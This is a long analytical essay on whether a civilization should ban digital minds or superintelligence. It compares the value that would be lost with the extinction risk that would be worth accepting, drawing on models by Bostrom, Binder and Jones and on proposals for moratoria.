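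Researchers are still a long way from emulating a human brain. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly, and showed a virtual fly walking, grooming and feeding. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, explains how little of such a model comes from measurement. The map of a female fly's brain covers 139,255 neurons and about 50 million connections, but shows only which cells touch and how often. A model built on it in 2024 gave every neuron the same firing threshold, because nobody can measure them all. The model still predicted which cells make a fly extend its proboscis when it tastes sugar, and tests on living flies confirmed some of its predictions but not others.

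Mapping brains is getting much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues put the recent cost for young zebrafish at about $100 a neuron. At that price, a human brain of 10^11 neurons would cost $10 trillion. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* argues that new methods could map a mouse's 70 million neurons for $100 million. At that price per neuron, a human brain would cost about $140 billion, though human neurons are larger. Recording activity is harder, and according to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has yet recorded every signal from even 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. These difficulties suggest a delay of decades or perhaps centuries, which hardly matters for the cosmic total.

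### How many minds a star could run

How much detail an emulation needs matters much more than when emulation arrives. Bostrom's total assumes 10^17 operations a second for each mind. Most experts at the workshop behind Sandberg and Bostrom's report expected emulation to need one of three levels of detail, which require from 10^18 to 10^25 operations a second.

The table divides Bostrom's 10^42 operations per second per star by these computing requirements. It then gives the retained share f for a civilization without digital minds, first with Bostrom's 10^10 people per star and then with the 2 × 10^19 that Newberry thinks could live in artificial habitats around the Sun.

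| What the model tracks | Operations per second for one mind | Minds per star | f with people on planets | f with people in habitats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's assumption | 10^17 | 10^25 | 10^-15 | 2 × 10^-6 |
| Firing of neurons and state of synapses | 10^18 | 10^24 | 10^-14 | 2 × 10^-5 |
| Electrical state of each part of a neuron | 10^22 | 10^20 | 10^-10 | 0.2 |
| Cell chemistry as well | 10^25 | 10^17 | 10^-7 | 1 |

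If people can live only on planets, the break-even probability p* is almost 100% in every row. With habitats, it falls to 80% in the third row and to zero in the last, where each star could support 200 times as many biological people as emulations. The factor of 10^15 therefore assumes both that emulations need little computation and that biological settlements use resources very inefficiently. However, Sandberg and Bostrom expect later emulations to need less detail than early ones, once people learn what they can leave out.

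### Minds designed from scratch

Designers could also make minds that are not copies of anyone, and these would not need to simulate the chemistry of a human cell. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, list nine ways in which such minds might get far more well-being than people do from the same resources. They could copy themselves quickly, live on less, and think thousands or perhaps millions of times faster. They might also feel more pleasure. Evolution may have made people's worst pains stronger than their best pleasures, because a fire can end all of a person's chances of reproducing in a few moments, while no single meal or sexual encounter can improve those chances by as much. A designer could make a mind whose best pleasures are as strong as the worst pains.

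Other items on the list depend on what makes a life go well. If a good life consists of getting what one wants, a designer could create minds whose only desire is that a red button be pressed once. If it consists of friendship or achievement, digital minds might have more of both than humans do. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that a wide range of popular theories would favor giving resources to digital minds over biological humans.

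Suppose that designed minds get 100 times as much well-being from each unit of computing as emulations do. This matters most when digital minds have only a small advantage in numbers. With people on planets, it changes nothing important because f was already tiny. With people in habitats and emulations that need 10^22 operations a second, it cuts f from 0.2 to 0.002 and raises p* from 80% to 99.8%.

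Some people see such efficient minds as a reason for a ban. Shulman and Bostrom cite Nicholas Agar's argument that beings with much stronger claims than ours could oblige us to hand over everything we have. They reply with a compromise in which digital minds get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%, which could still make humans far richer than today. This compromise would be hard to maintain when digital minds greatly outnumber and outthink humans. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that the argument confuses one mind having a stronger claim than a person with many minds having a stronger combined claim. That distinction matters for deciding who should get what, but not for adding up total well-being.

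Speed could matter even to someone who counts only people alive today. If those people have 40 years left and emulation makes their minds run a thousand times faster, they get 40,000 years of experience. With no substitute for emulation, f is 0.001 and p* is 99.9%. But current scanning methods destroy the brain. The calculation also assumes that the emulation would be the same person, not a new person with the same memories.

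### If digital minds might not be conscious

Sandberg and Bostrom say that a conscious emulation is possible only if different physical systems can produce the same mental states. Many people doubt that they can. An emulation's claim to be conscious would not resolve this doubt, because an accurate copy of a person's behavior would include making that claim.

Such doubts barely affect p* if the only alternative is people on planets. If c is the probability that digital minds are conscious, and they are worth nothing if they are not, then f is about 10^-15/c. Lowering p* to 50% would require c to be about 2 × 10^-15, and nobody has an argument against machine consciousness strong enough to justify a probability that low.

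Doubt about whether anything could replace digital minds affects f much more than doubt about whether they are conscious. A 90% chance that digital minds are not conscious raises f tenfold, while a 10% chance that people could live in Newberry's habitats raises f by a factor of 200 million.

Living brains without bodies, connected to virtual worlds, may be a better substitute for digital minds than habitats. Newberry's digital estimate gives 1% of starlight to minds that use 20 watts each, which is also what a living brain uses. If people could feed living brains on 1% of the Sun's light, the Sun could support 2 × 10^23 of them. That matches Newberry's digital figure and is 2% of Bostrom's. Nobody knows how to keep a human brain alive and well without a body, and many would find the idea repellent, but the comparison shows that much of the gain comes from doing without bodies, houses and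 farms rather than from using computers.

Doubts about whether digital minds are conscious start to matter when the substitute is that good. The table assumes a civilization that builds digital minds eventually learns whether they are conscious and switches to the living alternative if they are not. The last column uses the simple logarithmic scale, with one life as the unit and people on planets as the alternative.

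| Chance that digital minds are conscious (c) | p* with people on planets | p* with living brains | p* on the logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | almost 100% | 98% | 39% |
| 50% | almost 100% | 96% | 25% |
| 10% | almost 100% | 83% | 6% |
| 1% | almost 100% | 33% | 0.6% |

A civilization that never learned whether digital minds are conscious might fill the universe with machines that felt nothing, while believing it had succeeded. It could guard against this by setting aside a tiny share of each star's light for biological people. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so a civilization could keep an inhabited planet around each star and use almost all the remaining light to run computers. If the computers turned out not to be conscious, it would still have all the people it would have had under a ban on digital minds. Doubt about consciousness is therefore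 a better reason to protect biological people's share of the light than to give up digital minds.

Many readers will object that this reasoning lets absurd hypotheses determine what a civilization should do. The computers that run humanlike digital minds, at 10^17 operations a second each, could instead run 10^15 times as many programs about as simple as a thermostat, at 100 operations a second each. If there is one chance in a billion that each program has a life as good as a person's, their expected value is a million times that of the humanlike minds. The argument that a ban on digital minds would forgo enormous value would then also imply that a civilization should replace the humanlike minds with these simple programs.

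This is a serious problem for anyone who multiplies small credences by vast numbers, though rejecting recklessness in general creates problems of its own. Shulman and Bostrom note that some ways of handling moral uncertainty would direct all resources to the most efficient minds, even if this is unlikely to be the best use of those resources. They find it more plausible to set some aside for existing humans. The objection is much weaker against someone who thinks c is 10% or 50%, because people often act on chances of that size. It still applies to accepting a 99.9999% risk of extinction for the sake of those minds, because that gamble is very unlikely to succeed, however likely the minds are to be conscious.

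### If most of them suffer

Digital minds could also have bad lives, and the ease of copying would multiply those too. Shulman and Bostrom describe how ordinary software practice might lead to such lives. Owners could delete each mind as soon as a better version came out, and competition could push wages down to the cost of electricity. *The problem of artificial suffering* adds that artificial minds could vastly outnumber all the biological minds that have ever lived, and that an outbreak of suffering among them seems irreversible.

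In *Artificial Suffering*, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2021) calls for a worldwide moratorium until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He argues that nobody should risk a dramatic and irrevocable increase in suffering without very good reasons, and that nobody can calculate this risk without a good theory of consciousness or suffering. He also assumes that preventing suffering matters more than increasing happiness.

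Metzinger does not intend the ban to be permanent. He wants research on suffering to continue during the ban, and the results might justify ending it early, extending it past 2050 or allowing only some kinds of conscious machine.

He proposes four conditions that a system must meet to suffer:

- It is conscious.
- It has a conscious model of itself, so that it experiences a state as its own.
- Some of its states are ones it wants to end.
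- It cannot experience these states as mere representations, and so cannot distance itself from them.

If Metzinger is right, engineers could prevent suffering by blocking any one of these. He quotes Agarwal and Edelman's suggestion that a machine might keep the useful functions of pain while identifying only with awareness itself. They warn that some such designs would need more computing. On Bostrom's figures, even a tenfold increase would leave 10^14 times as many minds as a civilization without digital minds would have, so safer designs would sacrifice little on a cosmic scale. They may still be commercially costly, since Metzinger expects suffering to become profitable if it makes machines learn faster. *Digital Minds*, however, considers it possible that conscious designs will have little or no commercial value.

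*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) replies that Metzinger's case is unsound as it stands and rests on a category error. If the error is to treat machines as the kind of thing that can suffer, critics would need to be extremely sure of it before dismissing the danger, for the same reason that doubters need to be extremely sure before dismissing the potential benefit. The moratorium would also be hard to apply, because without a theory of consciousness nobody can say which research "knowingly risks" creating it. Metzinger worries that the research needed to prevent artificial suffering might be the first to produce it.

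Whether digital minds would be good or bad on balance depends on the average value of their lives. The chance that they are conscious, c, does not affect this, because it scales the good and the bad equally. If the average digital life were even a millionth as good as a human one, f would be 10^-9 and p* almost 100%. If the average were slightly below zero, building digital minds on that scale would be worse than a ban even with no risk of extinction. For someone who thinks a bad life is nine times as bad as a good one is good, the average is positive only if more than 90% of the lives are good. On some person-affecting views, bad lives count against an outcome but extra good ones do not count in its favor, so any real chance of bad lives would justify a ban unless digital minds benefited existing people.

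When the case for building digital minds is this close, waiting for better information is worthwhile. Suppose there is a 60% chance that digital lives would be good and a 40% chance that they would be equally bad. Building them then has an expected value of 20% of the value of the best outcome. If 29 years of research raised the chance of good lives to 90%, the expected value would rise to 80%, while the delay would lose about one part in 35 million on Bostrom's figures. People alive now would lose much more. If they have 40 years left on average and their death rate is constant, about half would die during those 29 years and miss any chance of emulation that the banned research might have given them.

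Delay loses so little value on the total view that a society safe from other dangers could keep renewing a moratorium on digital minds. Even people who now expect most such minds to suffer therefore have little reason to make the ban permanent, unless they think later generations would lift it carelessly.

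## What would be lost without superintelligence

A superintelligence would be an artificial system that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. Many people fear that it would kill everyone, but very few of them say that nobody should ever build it. Most opponents want a moratorium that later generations could lift. By Bostrom's figures, building it a thousand years late would forfeit about a millionth of the future's value. Never building it could forfeit anything from a small fraction to nearly all of the future's value.

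### Who wants a ban, and for how long

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), want governments to stop work on superintelligence immediately. Yet Yudkowsky writes in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* that he and Soares would consider it "a great tragedy" if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds, and that "now or never" is a false choice. In *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, on the book's website, they say humanity should build superintelligence someday. They also predict that one built in a hurry would probably leave the galaxies it reached empty and lifeless, so for them the size of the future is a reason to stop now.

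Their draft treaty is meant to buy time, but it would be harder to end than this position suggests and could stay in force after the danger had passed. The website's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* has "unlimited duration". It includes no plan for resuming development because the drafters thought agreeing on one would be an extra difficult step. A council could loosen the technical limits by majority vote, but changing the treaty's purpose would require every member's consent. If 190 countries each had an independent 99% chance of agreeing, there would be about a 15% chance that all of them agreed. A country could leave with a year's notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips, and others could still sabotage or bomb any superintelligence project there.

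The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, has published a related draft agreement that would make a halt easier to end. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) calls for a halt until AI development can proceed without catastrophic risks. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the United States and China would run the agreement at first and could amend it by consensus. The halt is meant to gain time, partly for research into how to design superhuman minds safely.

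The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, has more than 71,000 signatures. It calls for a prohibition on building superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that people will build it safely and controllably. Neither condition has a deadline, so the prohibition would be permanent if scientists never agreed.

Most calls in 2026 to slow AI development also sought more time, but one proposal went further. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a regulator had set safety rules, according to his Senate office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American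 politician to propose an outright ban. Sanders argued that AI companies admit they are losing control of their technology, and that the public, not a few "Big Tech oligarchs", should determine humanity's future. Both are good reasons to stop the companies, but neither explains why the public should not build superintelligence later, if it learned how to control it. Congress could also repeal the law, so "permanent" here means that the ban has no end date.

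The clearest case for never building superintelligence comes from Stop AI, a civil resistance group. It argues that no experiment could show that a smarter-than-human AI will stay safe forever. That is true, but no experiment could show that humanity will stay safe without one either. A demand for proof would rule out both choices, so the decision should rest on the risks of each and what each could achieve. Stop AI also objects to mass unemployment and threats to democracy, and believes that human thought should always remain at the forefront of intelligence. That last belief does support a permanent ban, because safety research could not answer it.

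H.F., a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked why people can't accept the human condition as it was. In the future H.F. described, humans remain the dominant intelligent species for over 10,000 years, nobody pursues mind uploading or major life extension, and everyone dies within about a century of birth. H.F. added in a January 2024 note that permanently stalling technology no longer seemed realistic.

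### Whether a civilization without it must stagnate

Some people who prioritize the long-term future think a world like H.F.'s would be almost as bad as extinction. They argue that to reach technological maturity, humanity would have to protect itself from natural disasters, end scarcity and settle other stars. These tasks are far beyond present abilities, and some could take millennia without AI. Settling the stars would mean managing machines and societies separated by light years, which would almost certainly require autonomous artificial agents. Without advanced AI, humanity might survive for a long time, but it would stay small and exposed to disaster.

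Much of this argument concerns what people can't do yet, or can't do quickly. Settling other stars requires industry that can make everything it needs and equipment that lasts for thousands of years. Both are very hard to achieve, but nobody has shown that either requires a superhuman mind. Tipler's probes needed computers only about as intelligent as people, and human crews could do some of the same work.

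Natural disasters are even weaker evidence that humanity needs superintelligence. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the average wait for one that would wipe out humanity is more than 870,000 years. A ship like Orion might push an asteroid off course, and humanity has perhaps a billion years to find somewhere else to live before the brightening Sun makes Earth uninhabitable.

The best reply to the stagnation argument is that research could continue for a very long time. Ten million researchers working for a million years would do as much work as 250 billion people with forty-year careers, more than twice the number of people who have ever lived. On Ord's figures, a million-year delay would put only about 0.02% of the reachable galaxies out of reach. If superintelligence would only finish the same work sooner, the retained share f is close to 1, provided humanity survives that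 long.

| Yearly risk of extinction | Chance of surviving 1,000 years | 10,000 years | 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 0.005% | practically zero |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 37% | practically zero |
| 1 in 870,000 | 99.9% | 98.9% | 32% |
| 1 in 10 million | 99.99% | 99.9% | 90% |

If the risk stayed at its supposed current level of about 0.1% a year, the researchers would almost certainly never finish. But the risk could fall before they finished everything. Self-sufficient settlements away from Earth would protect against many disasters, and people might build them long before they knew how to use a whole star's energy. The outcome depends mainly on whether unaided people can make civilization much safer within a few thousand years.

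Giving up superintelligence might give societies more time to defend against dangerous technologies. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) argues that superintelligence would speed up the discovery of both dangerous and useful technologies, perhaps a hundredfold, while many defenses would still be built only as fast as institutions can act. He has "considerable faith in human ingenuity" to deal with problems as they arise without superintelligence. He describes his graphs of these trends as aids to intuition, not rigorous models. A superintelligence might also help people build defenses faster. If it led someone to a weapon that killed everyone, that would count as part of p, the risk of building superintelligence, and would not change f.

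### Reasons to expect a ceiling

Even unlimited time would not help if some necessary idea were too hard for people. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that nothing guarantees that humanity can solve the problems it faces. Their main example is the alignment problem, how to make an AI system reliably pursue what its makers intend. They think it is solvable in principle but beyond today's researchers. A permanent ban would remove the need to solve this problem, so the example is poor evidence that people would get stuck without superintelligence.

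Other problems might be just as hard. A researcher has only a few decades to learn a field and add to it, and the amount to learn keeps growing. Teams can divide the work, but they may miss an idea that requires one person to understand all the parts at once. However, writing, mathematics and computers have greatly extended what people can work out. Nobody has identified an essential technology beyond human understanding, but it is hard to know how much weight to give this, since people would probably struggle to describe an idea they were unable to have.

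The loss would depend heavily on where progress stopped. If people settled the universe but their computers were only half as efficient as possible, they might keep half the value. If their chips never got better than Nvidia's H100, they would keep about one part in 10,000 of what Drexler's nanocomputers could support. If they never left the Solar System, they would keep almost nothing. So f is tiny only if progress stops closer to today's technology than to the limits of physics.

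Institutions may set a different limit. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that AI as capable as people would make it technically possible for an institution to pursue the same goals for millions and plausibly trillions of years. Computers can store a detailed record of those goals and correct copying errors. They could also store whole minds, which the institution could later consult about what the founders meant. Keeping copies in many places would protect this information from local disasters.

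Human institutions have nothing comparable, because their members die and successors change their minds. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which had no end date, in 1987, and the United States withdrew 32 years later. Even an institution with a 1% chance of failing each century would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting 100,000 years.

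But a civilization could spread without a central institution. If one settlement collapsed, its neighbors could resettle the site, so instability might waste only some of the resources unless settlements could destroy one another across space. Stability can also be bad. Yudkowsky and Soares say that locking civilization into the values of 21st-century humans forever would be "outright dystopian", and the same technology could preserve a cruel regime. Forgoing it might therefore lose little or even be beneficial. And a ban on superintelligence alone would not rule out the technology that Finnveden and colleagues describe, which needs only human-level AI.

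People who can't keep an institution going for 100,000 years probably can't enforce a treaty banning superintelligence for that long either, and the proposed treaty's drafters think that even one breach could be fatal. Unless machines enforced the ban, it would probably end in repeal, violation or the collapse of civilization. After a repeal or violation, the loss would depend mainly on how dangerous superintelligence was by then.

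### What could do its work

Narrow AI, which handles one kind of task, is the least controversial substitute. It could help people design medicines, find materials and run factories. People would still have to choose the problems and combine results from different fields, and a narrow system might fail on a distant planet if something unforeseen happened. MIRI would allow narrow systems for medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation, and could authorize some specialized training runs.

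Stop AI would leave much less. It wants to lower the legal limit on training a neural network to 10^12 operations in total and phase out any network that needed more. An H100 would reach that limit in about a thousandth of a second. The group says this would allow some specialized tools, but the limit would rule out most modern narrow AI.

In 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would give advice without taking action or having goals of its own. It would build theories to explain what people observe and estimate how likely different answers to a question are. Human researchers could ask it which experiments to run. If it worked, it could remove most of the limits on what people can understand.

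A system that only answered questions would leave people to act on its answers, either by travelling with the machines or by directing them from home. People could also use correct answers to do harm. Nielsen argues that any deep enough understanding of the world can serve good and bad ends, so a system that only explained biology might still help someone design a pandemic.

A ban might well cover such an adviser. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar) defines superintelligence to include any AI system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A useful Scientist AI would almost certainly meet this definition. An adviser that outperformed the best scientists in practically every field would also be a superintelligence in the ordinary sense, whether or not it could act. A civilization that wanted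 to keep such an adviser would have to limit its ban to superintelligences that act on their own.

Yudkowsky and Soares favor making people smarter as the substitute. They hope biotechnology could produce researchers who are one or two steps beyond Einstein or John von Neumann and better at noticing their own mistakes. These people would have roughly the same emotions and motives as anyone else, though Yudkowsky and Soares admit that the researchers might try to seize power. The two expect the work to take years or decades and call its success very uncertain. They also want the enhanced researchers to design a safe superintelligence eventually, so they see enhancement mainly as a way to end the ban.

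If the ban never ended, enhanced people would have to do the research themselves. Biology would still limit their speed and lifespan, but each generation might improve the next, and over a million years their descendants could become far more capable than anyone today. None of the proposed bans on AI would obviously stop this enhancement, except perhaps where an implanted computer did most of the thinking, but H.F.'s version of accepting the human condition would stop it. Nielsen is unsure whether enhancement would make civilization safer, because smarter people could also speed up the race to invent dangerous things.

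### How much a civilization would keep

A ban on superintelligence alone would leave people free to use enhancement, narrow AI, better chips and digital minds. The retained share under such a ban is roughly the product of three quantities. The values below are all guesses, and they assume that a civilization with a safe superintelligence would score close to 1 on each quantity.

| Quantity | Pessimistic | Optimistic |
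|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving until civilization is secure | 0.4 | 0.95 |
| Chance that people can invent what they need | 0.5 | 0.98 |
| How well they use resources, compared with a civilization guided by superintelligence | 0.5 | 0.97 |
| Retained share (f) | 0.1 | 0.9 |

This range puts the break-even probability p* between 10% and 90%, which is too wide to settle much, but it rules out the very small values of f that appear when nothing can replace a technology. To get f below 0.01, someone would have to be about 99% sure that people without superintelligence will die out, get stuck or waste nearly everything, and the evidence is too thin for that confidence. f could also be higher than 0.9, and giving up superintelligence might even increase the future's value if a superintelligence would have locked in mediocre values and a slower civilization would find better ones.

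A broader ban could retain far less. MIRI would restrict research into more efficient AI chips, which makes sense for a temporary halt. If that restriction were permanent, digital minds might have to run on chips no better than today's. Sanders and Casar's proposed definition could cover digital minds themselves, because a digital person would match human performance across many tasks. The draft treaty's definition of training is also broad enough to include a digital person's ordinary learning. At 10^17 operations a second, that person would reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations in about four months.

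The next table multiplies the range of 0.1 to 0.9 by the losses from giving up better chips and digital minds. It gives digital minds full weight and uses the earlier estimate that living brains without bodies could provide about 2% of Bostrom's total.

| What the ban covers | f if living brains cannot replace digital minds | f if they can |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence only | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
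| More efficient chips as well | about 10^-5 to 10^-4 | 0.002 to 0.02 |
| Digital minds as well | about 10^-16 to 10^-15 | 0.002 to 0.02 |

For someone who gives digital minds no weight, f stays between about 0.1 and 0.9 under all three bans, minus whatever is lost by settling space without human-level machines.

The narrowest ban may be impossible to enforce forever. In *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people might be able to do meaningful AI development on a laptop in ten years if chips and algorithms keep improving. They want governments to prevent those improvements so that enforcement stays simple. A civilization that wanted both a lasting ban and better computers would have to inspect what people did with ordinary machines, including in settlements light-years away.

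## How much risk from superintelligence published models accept

Several researchers have built models that give more exact values for p* than "somewhere between 10% and 90%", but those values range from about 1% to 97%. The models differ mainly in whose lives they count and in what people could do instead of launching superintelligence. The spread doesn't come from different estimates of how dangerous superintelligence is, because the user of each model supplies that estimate.

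### Now or never for people alive today

The 97% figure comes from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which Bostrom released in February 2026. He counts only people who already exist. He had planned a second analysis that included future generations but left it for later work that he says "might never get done". He also sets aside what he calls arcane considerations, such as digital minds and aliens. The result therefore excludes the vast future considered in his earlier papers.

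Bostrom thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a fatal disease than like Russian roulette, the comparison some people make. His reason is that about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will die if nothing changes. He assumes that superintelligence would produce medicine that reverses aging, so that people of any age would die at the rate of healthy 20-year-olds today, about 0.07% a year. At that rate they would live another 1,400 years on average, instead of 40.

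Let m0 and m1 be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q0 and q1 the quality of life before and after. Launching raises people's quality-adjusted life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below

p* = 1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0)

The fraction is the retained share f, measured in years of life.

| Remaining years after a successful launch | p* if life is as good as before | p* if it is twice as good | p* if it is ten times as good |
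|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

In the second row superintelligence adds only 20 years, perhaps because aging turns out to be too hard to reverse.

The first row also applies only if nothing else could end aging in time, and one commenter complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely other medical research is to do so. As with atomically precise manufacturing, a 50% chance of a substitute would roughly halve p*, in this case to 49%.

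### When people can wait

Waiting has a cost and a benefit in Bostrom's model. About 2.5% of people die each year before superintelligence can help them, but the chance that the launch kills the rest falls as safety research advances. If that chance falls at a yearly rate s, his assumptions imply that people should launch once it has dropped to

(m0 − m1) / (m0 + s)

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk at which to launch | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 95% |
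|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2 years |

(Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years where this one has 31. A commenter who rebuilt the model spotted the mistake.)

Waiting achieves little when safety research is very slow, and a short wait is enough when it is very fast. The 97% threshold is right only if waiting achieves nothing. If risk falls by 10% a year, launching at a risk above 19% would be a mistake even for people who care only about their own generation.

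Someone who discounts future years by 3% a year should usually wait longer to launch, because most of the 1,400 years are far away and lose nearly all their weight, while a failed launch would take away years that are close. In the choice between launching now and never, this discount rate cuts p* from 97% to 44%. The effect can reverse if life after the launch would be much better, because impatient people want that better life sooner.

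Bostrom also considers people who value each extra year of life less than the one before. He points out that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. The next table adds these considerations one at a time, and each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| What the calculation includes | Wait if risk is 20% and falls 10% a year | Wait if risk is 50% and falls 10% a year | Wait if risk is 50% and falls 1% a year |
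|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | None |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29 years |
| Life twice as good after launch | None | 6.7 years | None |
| Diminishing value of extra years | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

The last column shows that when safety research is slow, the model can recommend either launching today or waiting for a generation at a 50% risk, depending on what one includes.

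Safety research probably won't advance at a steady rate, though. Bostrom expects the fastest progress just after someone builds a system capable of artificial general intelligence (AGI), because researchers can then study that system. In his scenarios, risk falls at an annual rate of 70% for about four months, 25% for the next year, 5% or 10% for the five years after that, and 2% from then on. Risk roughly halves in the first sixteen months. If AGI is five years away and risk falls by 5% a year until then, the best pause after AGI arrives is 1.3 years for a starting risk of 50% and five years for a starting risk of 95%.

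Bostrom recommends getting to AGI quickly, then pausing before using it widely, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." The advice depends on a burst of progress that he assumes and nobody has measured, and on the system staying under control while researchers study it.

He warns that real pauses might push the work into secret or military projects, or let computing power accumulate until progress resumes dangerously fast. They might also become permanent bans, which he thinks is especially likely under an international prohibition, since the work would have nowhere to continue. He prefers that a leading company use its lead to work on safety, because that pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he puts current leads at a few months, much shorter than many of the waits in his tables.

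### Counting the long-term future

Bostrom cites an earlier timing model by Binder (2021), in which the goal is to maximize humanity's chance of realizing its potential. The model counts extinction but not individual deaths. Let r be the yearly chance of extinction from everything except superintelligence, and suppose a successful launch permanently removes that danger. If S is the chance of surviving until the launch and p is the chance that the launch ends in catastrophe, humanity succeeds with probability S(1 − p).

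Waiting another year lowers S by a fraction r and raises 1 − p. The best time to launch is when the relative gain in 1 − p has shrunk to r, because from then on waiting loses more than it gains. If p falls at a steady rate s, this happens when

p = r / (r + s)

With a background risk of 0.1% a year and a deployment risk that falls by 10% a year, p is 0.001/0.101, or about 1%.

This formula is almost the same as Bostrom's, since m1 is tiny. Bostrom uses a death rate of 2.5% a year where Binder uses an extinction rate of 0.1%, and that difference alone raises the threshold from 1% to 19%.

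Suppose deployment risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. Following Bostrom's rule means launching after 9.4 years, which gives people alive today about 910 more years of life on average and humanity an 81% chance of success. Following Binder's rule means launching after about 38 years, which raises humanity's chance of success to 95% but gives people alive today only about 570 more years on average, because most of them die during the wait. On the total view, Binder's rule is clearly better, since a 14-percentage-point increase in the chance of securing humanity's entire future outweighs any benefit to one generation.

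Binder also noted that anyone who cares mainly about their own survival would take bigger risks. A government that faced a 1% yearly chance of destruction would launch at a risk of about 9%. A new safety technique that cut deployment risk from 20% to 8% could therefore make humanity less safe, if it led such a government to launch immediately when everyone else would be better off waiting for the risk to fall to 1%.

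Never launching is the worst choice in this model. Because the background risk is constant, a civilization that never launches is certain to die out eventually, while even a launch with a 99% chance of catastrophe would succeed one time in a hundred. In effect f is zero and p* is 100%.

That is no reason to hurry, because at a background risk of 0.1% a year, the chance of survival takes about 4,600 years to fall to 1%. People facing a 99% deployment risk could therefore search for a safer design for a very long time. The case against "never" fails if people can make the world safer without superintelligence. If the yearly risk started at 0.1% and halved every century, a civilization would have about an 87% chance of surviving indefinitely. If it could then achieve as much as one with superintelligence, p* would be only 13%.

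### Trading growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones asks how many years a society should use AI to grow richer when each year of use carries some risk of extinction. In the simple version, described in notes on his talk from the Princeton Bendheim Center for Finance (2023), a planner chooses the number of years that maximizes the chance of survival multiplied by the utility from consumption.

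Suppose that using AI makes consumption grow 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly risk of killing everyone. The planner should stop using it once people value a year of life as much as ten years of consumption. As people get richer, extra goods matter less to them and staying alive matters more, so they eventually reach that point.

The Digital Speaker's *AI*, a short popular summary, reports that on these numbers people might accept a one-in-three chance of catastrophe for a 50-fold rise in income over 40 years. This follows if utility is logarithmic, so that a 10% raise is worth the same to rich and poor, and if a year of life is worth six years of consumption at today's level. The next table changes only γ, the rate at which extra consumption loses its value. Logarithmic utility corresponds to a γ of 1, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner put γ at about 1.5.

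| γ | Years of use | Growth in income | Total risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 1.5 | 8 | 2.3-fold | 8% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6-fold | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3-fold | 2% |

If γ is above 1, the one-in-three figure is a poor guide to what most people would accept for money alone.

Bostrom reports that Jones's planner tolerates far more risk when AI also reduces mortality, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. With γ at 2, even infinite wealth would raise well-being by only a sixth, so a one-off gamble on it would justify a risk of at most 14%. If the same gamble also doubled everyone's remaining years, the limit would be 57%. Medical gains therefore justify most of the risk worth taking, as they do in Bostrom's model.

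The simple version treats the yearly risk as fixed, although people could spend money or time to reduce it. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, lists a follow-up paper on how much they should spend. *The Economics of p(doom)* concludes that society invests far too little in AI safety even if utility is logarithmic, which is the case in the table above that most favors taking risks. Houlden's version of *The AI Dilemma* allows a pause. Houlden found an error in the code in 2025, and the corrected results favor pausing in some cases.

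| Model | Whose welfare counts | Alternative to going ahead | Acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, now or never | People alive now | Never launching | 97%, or 33% if it adds only 20 years |
| Bostrom, with delay | People alive now | Waiting while risk falls 10% a year | 19% |
| Binder | Humanity as a whole, over the long term | Waiting while risk falls 10% a year | 1% |
| Jones | Members of one society, as consumers | Stopping and keeping the gains so far | 33% if γ is 1, 4% if γ is 2 |

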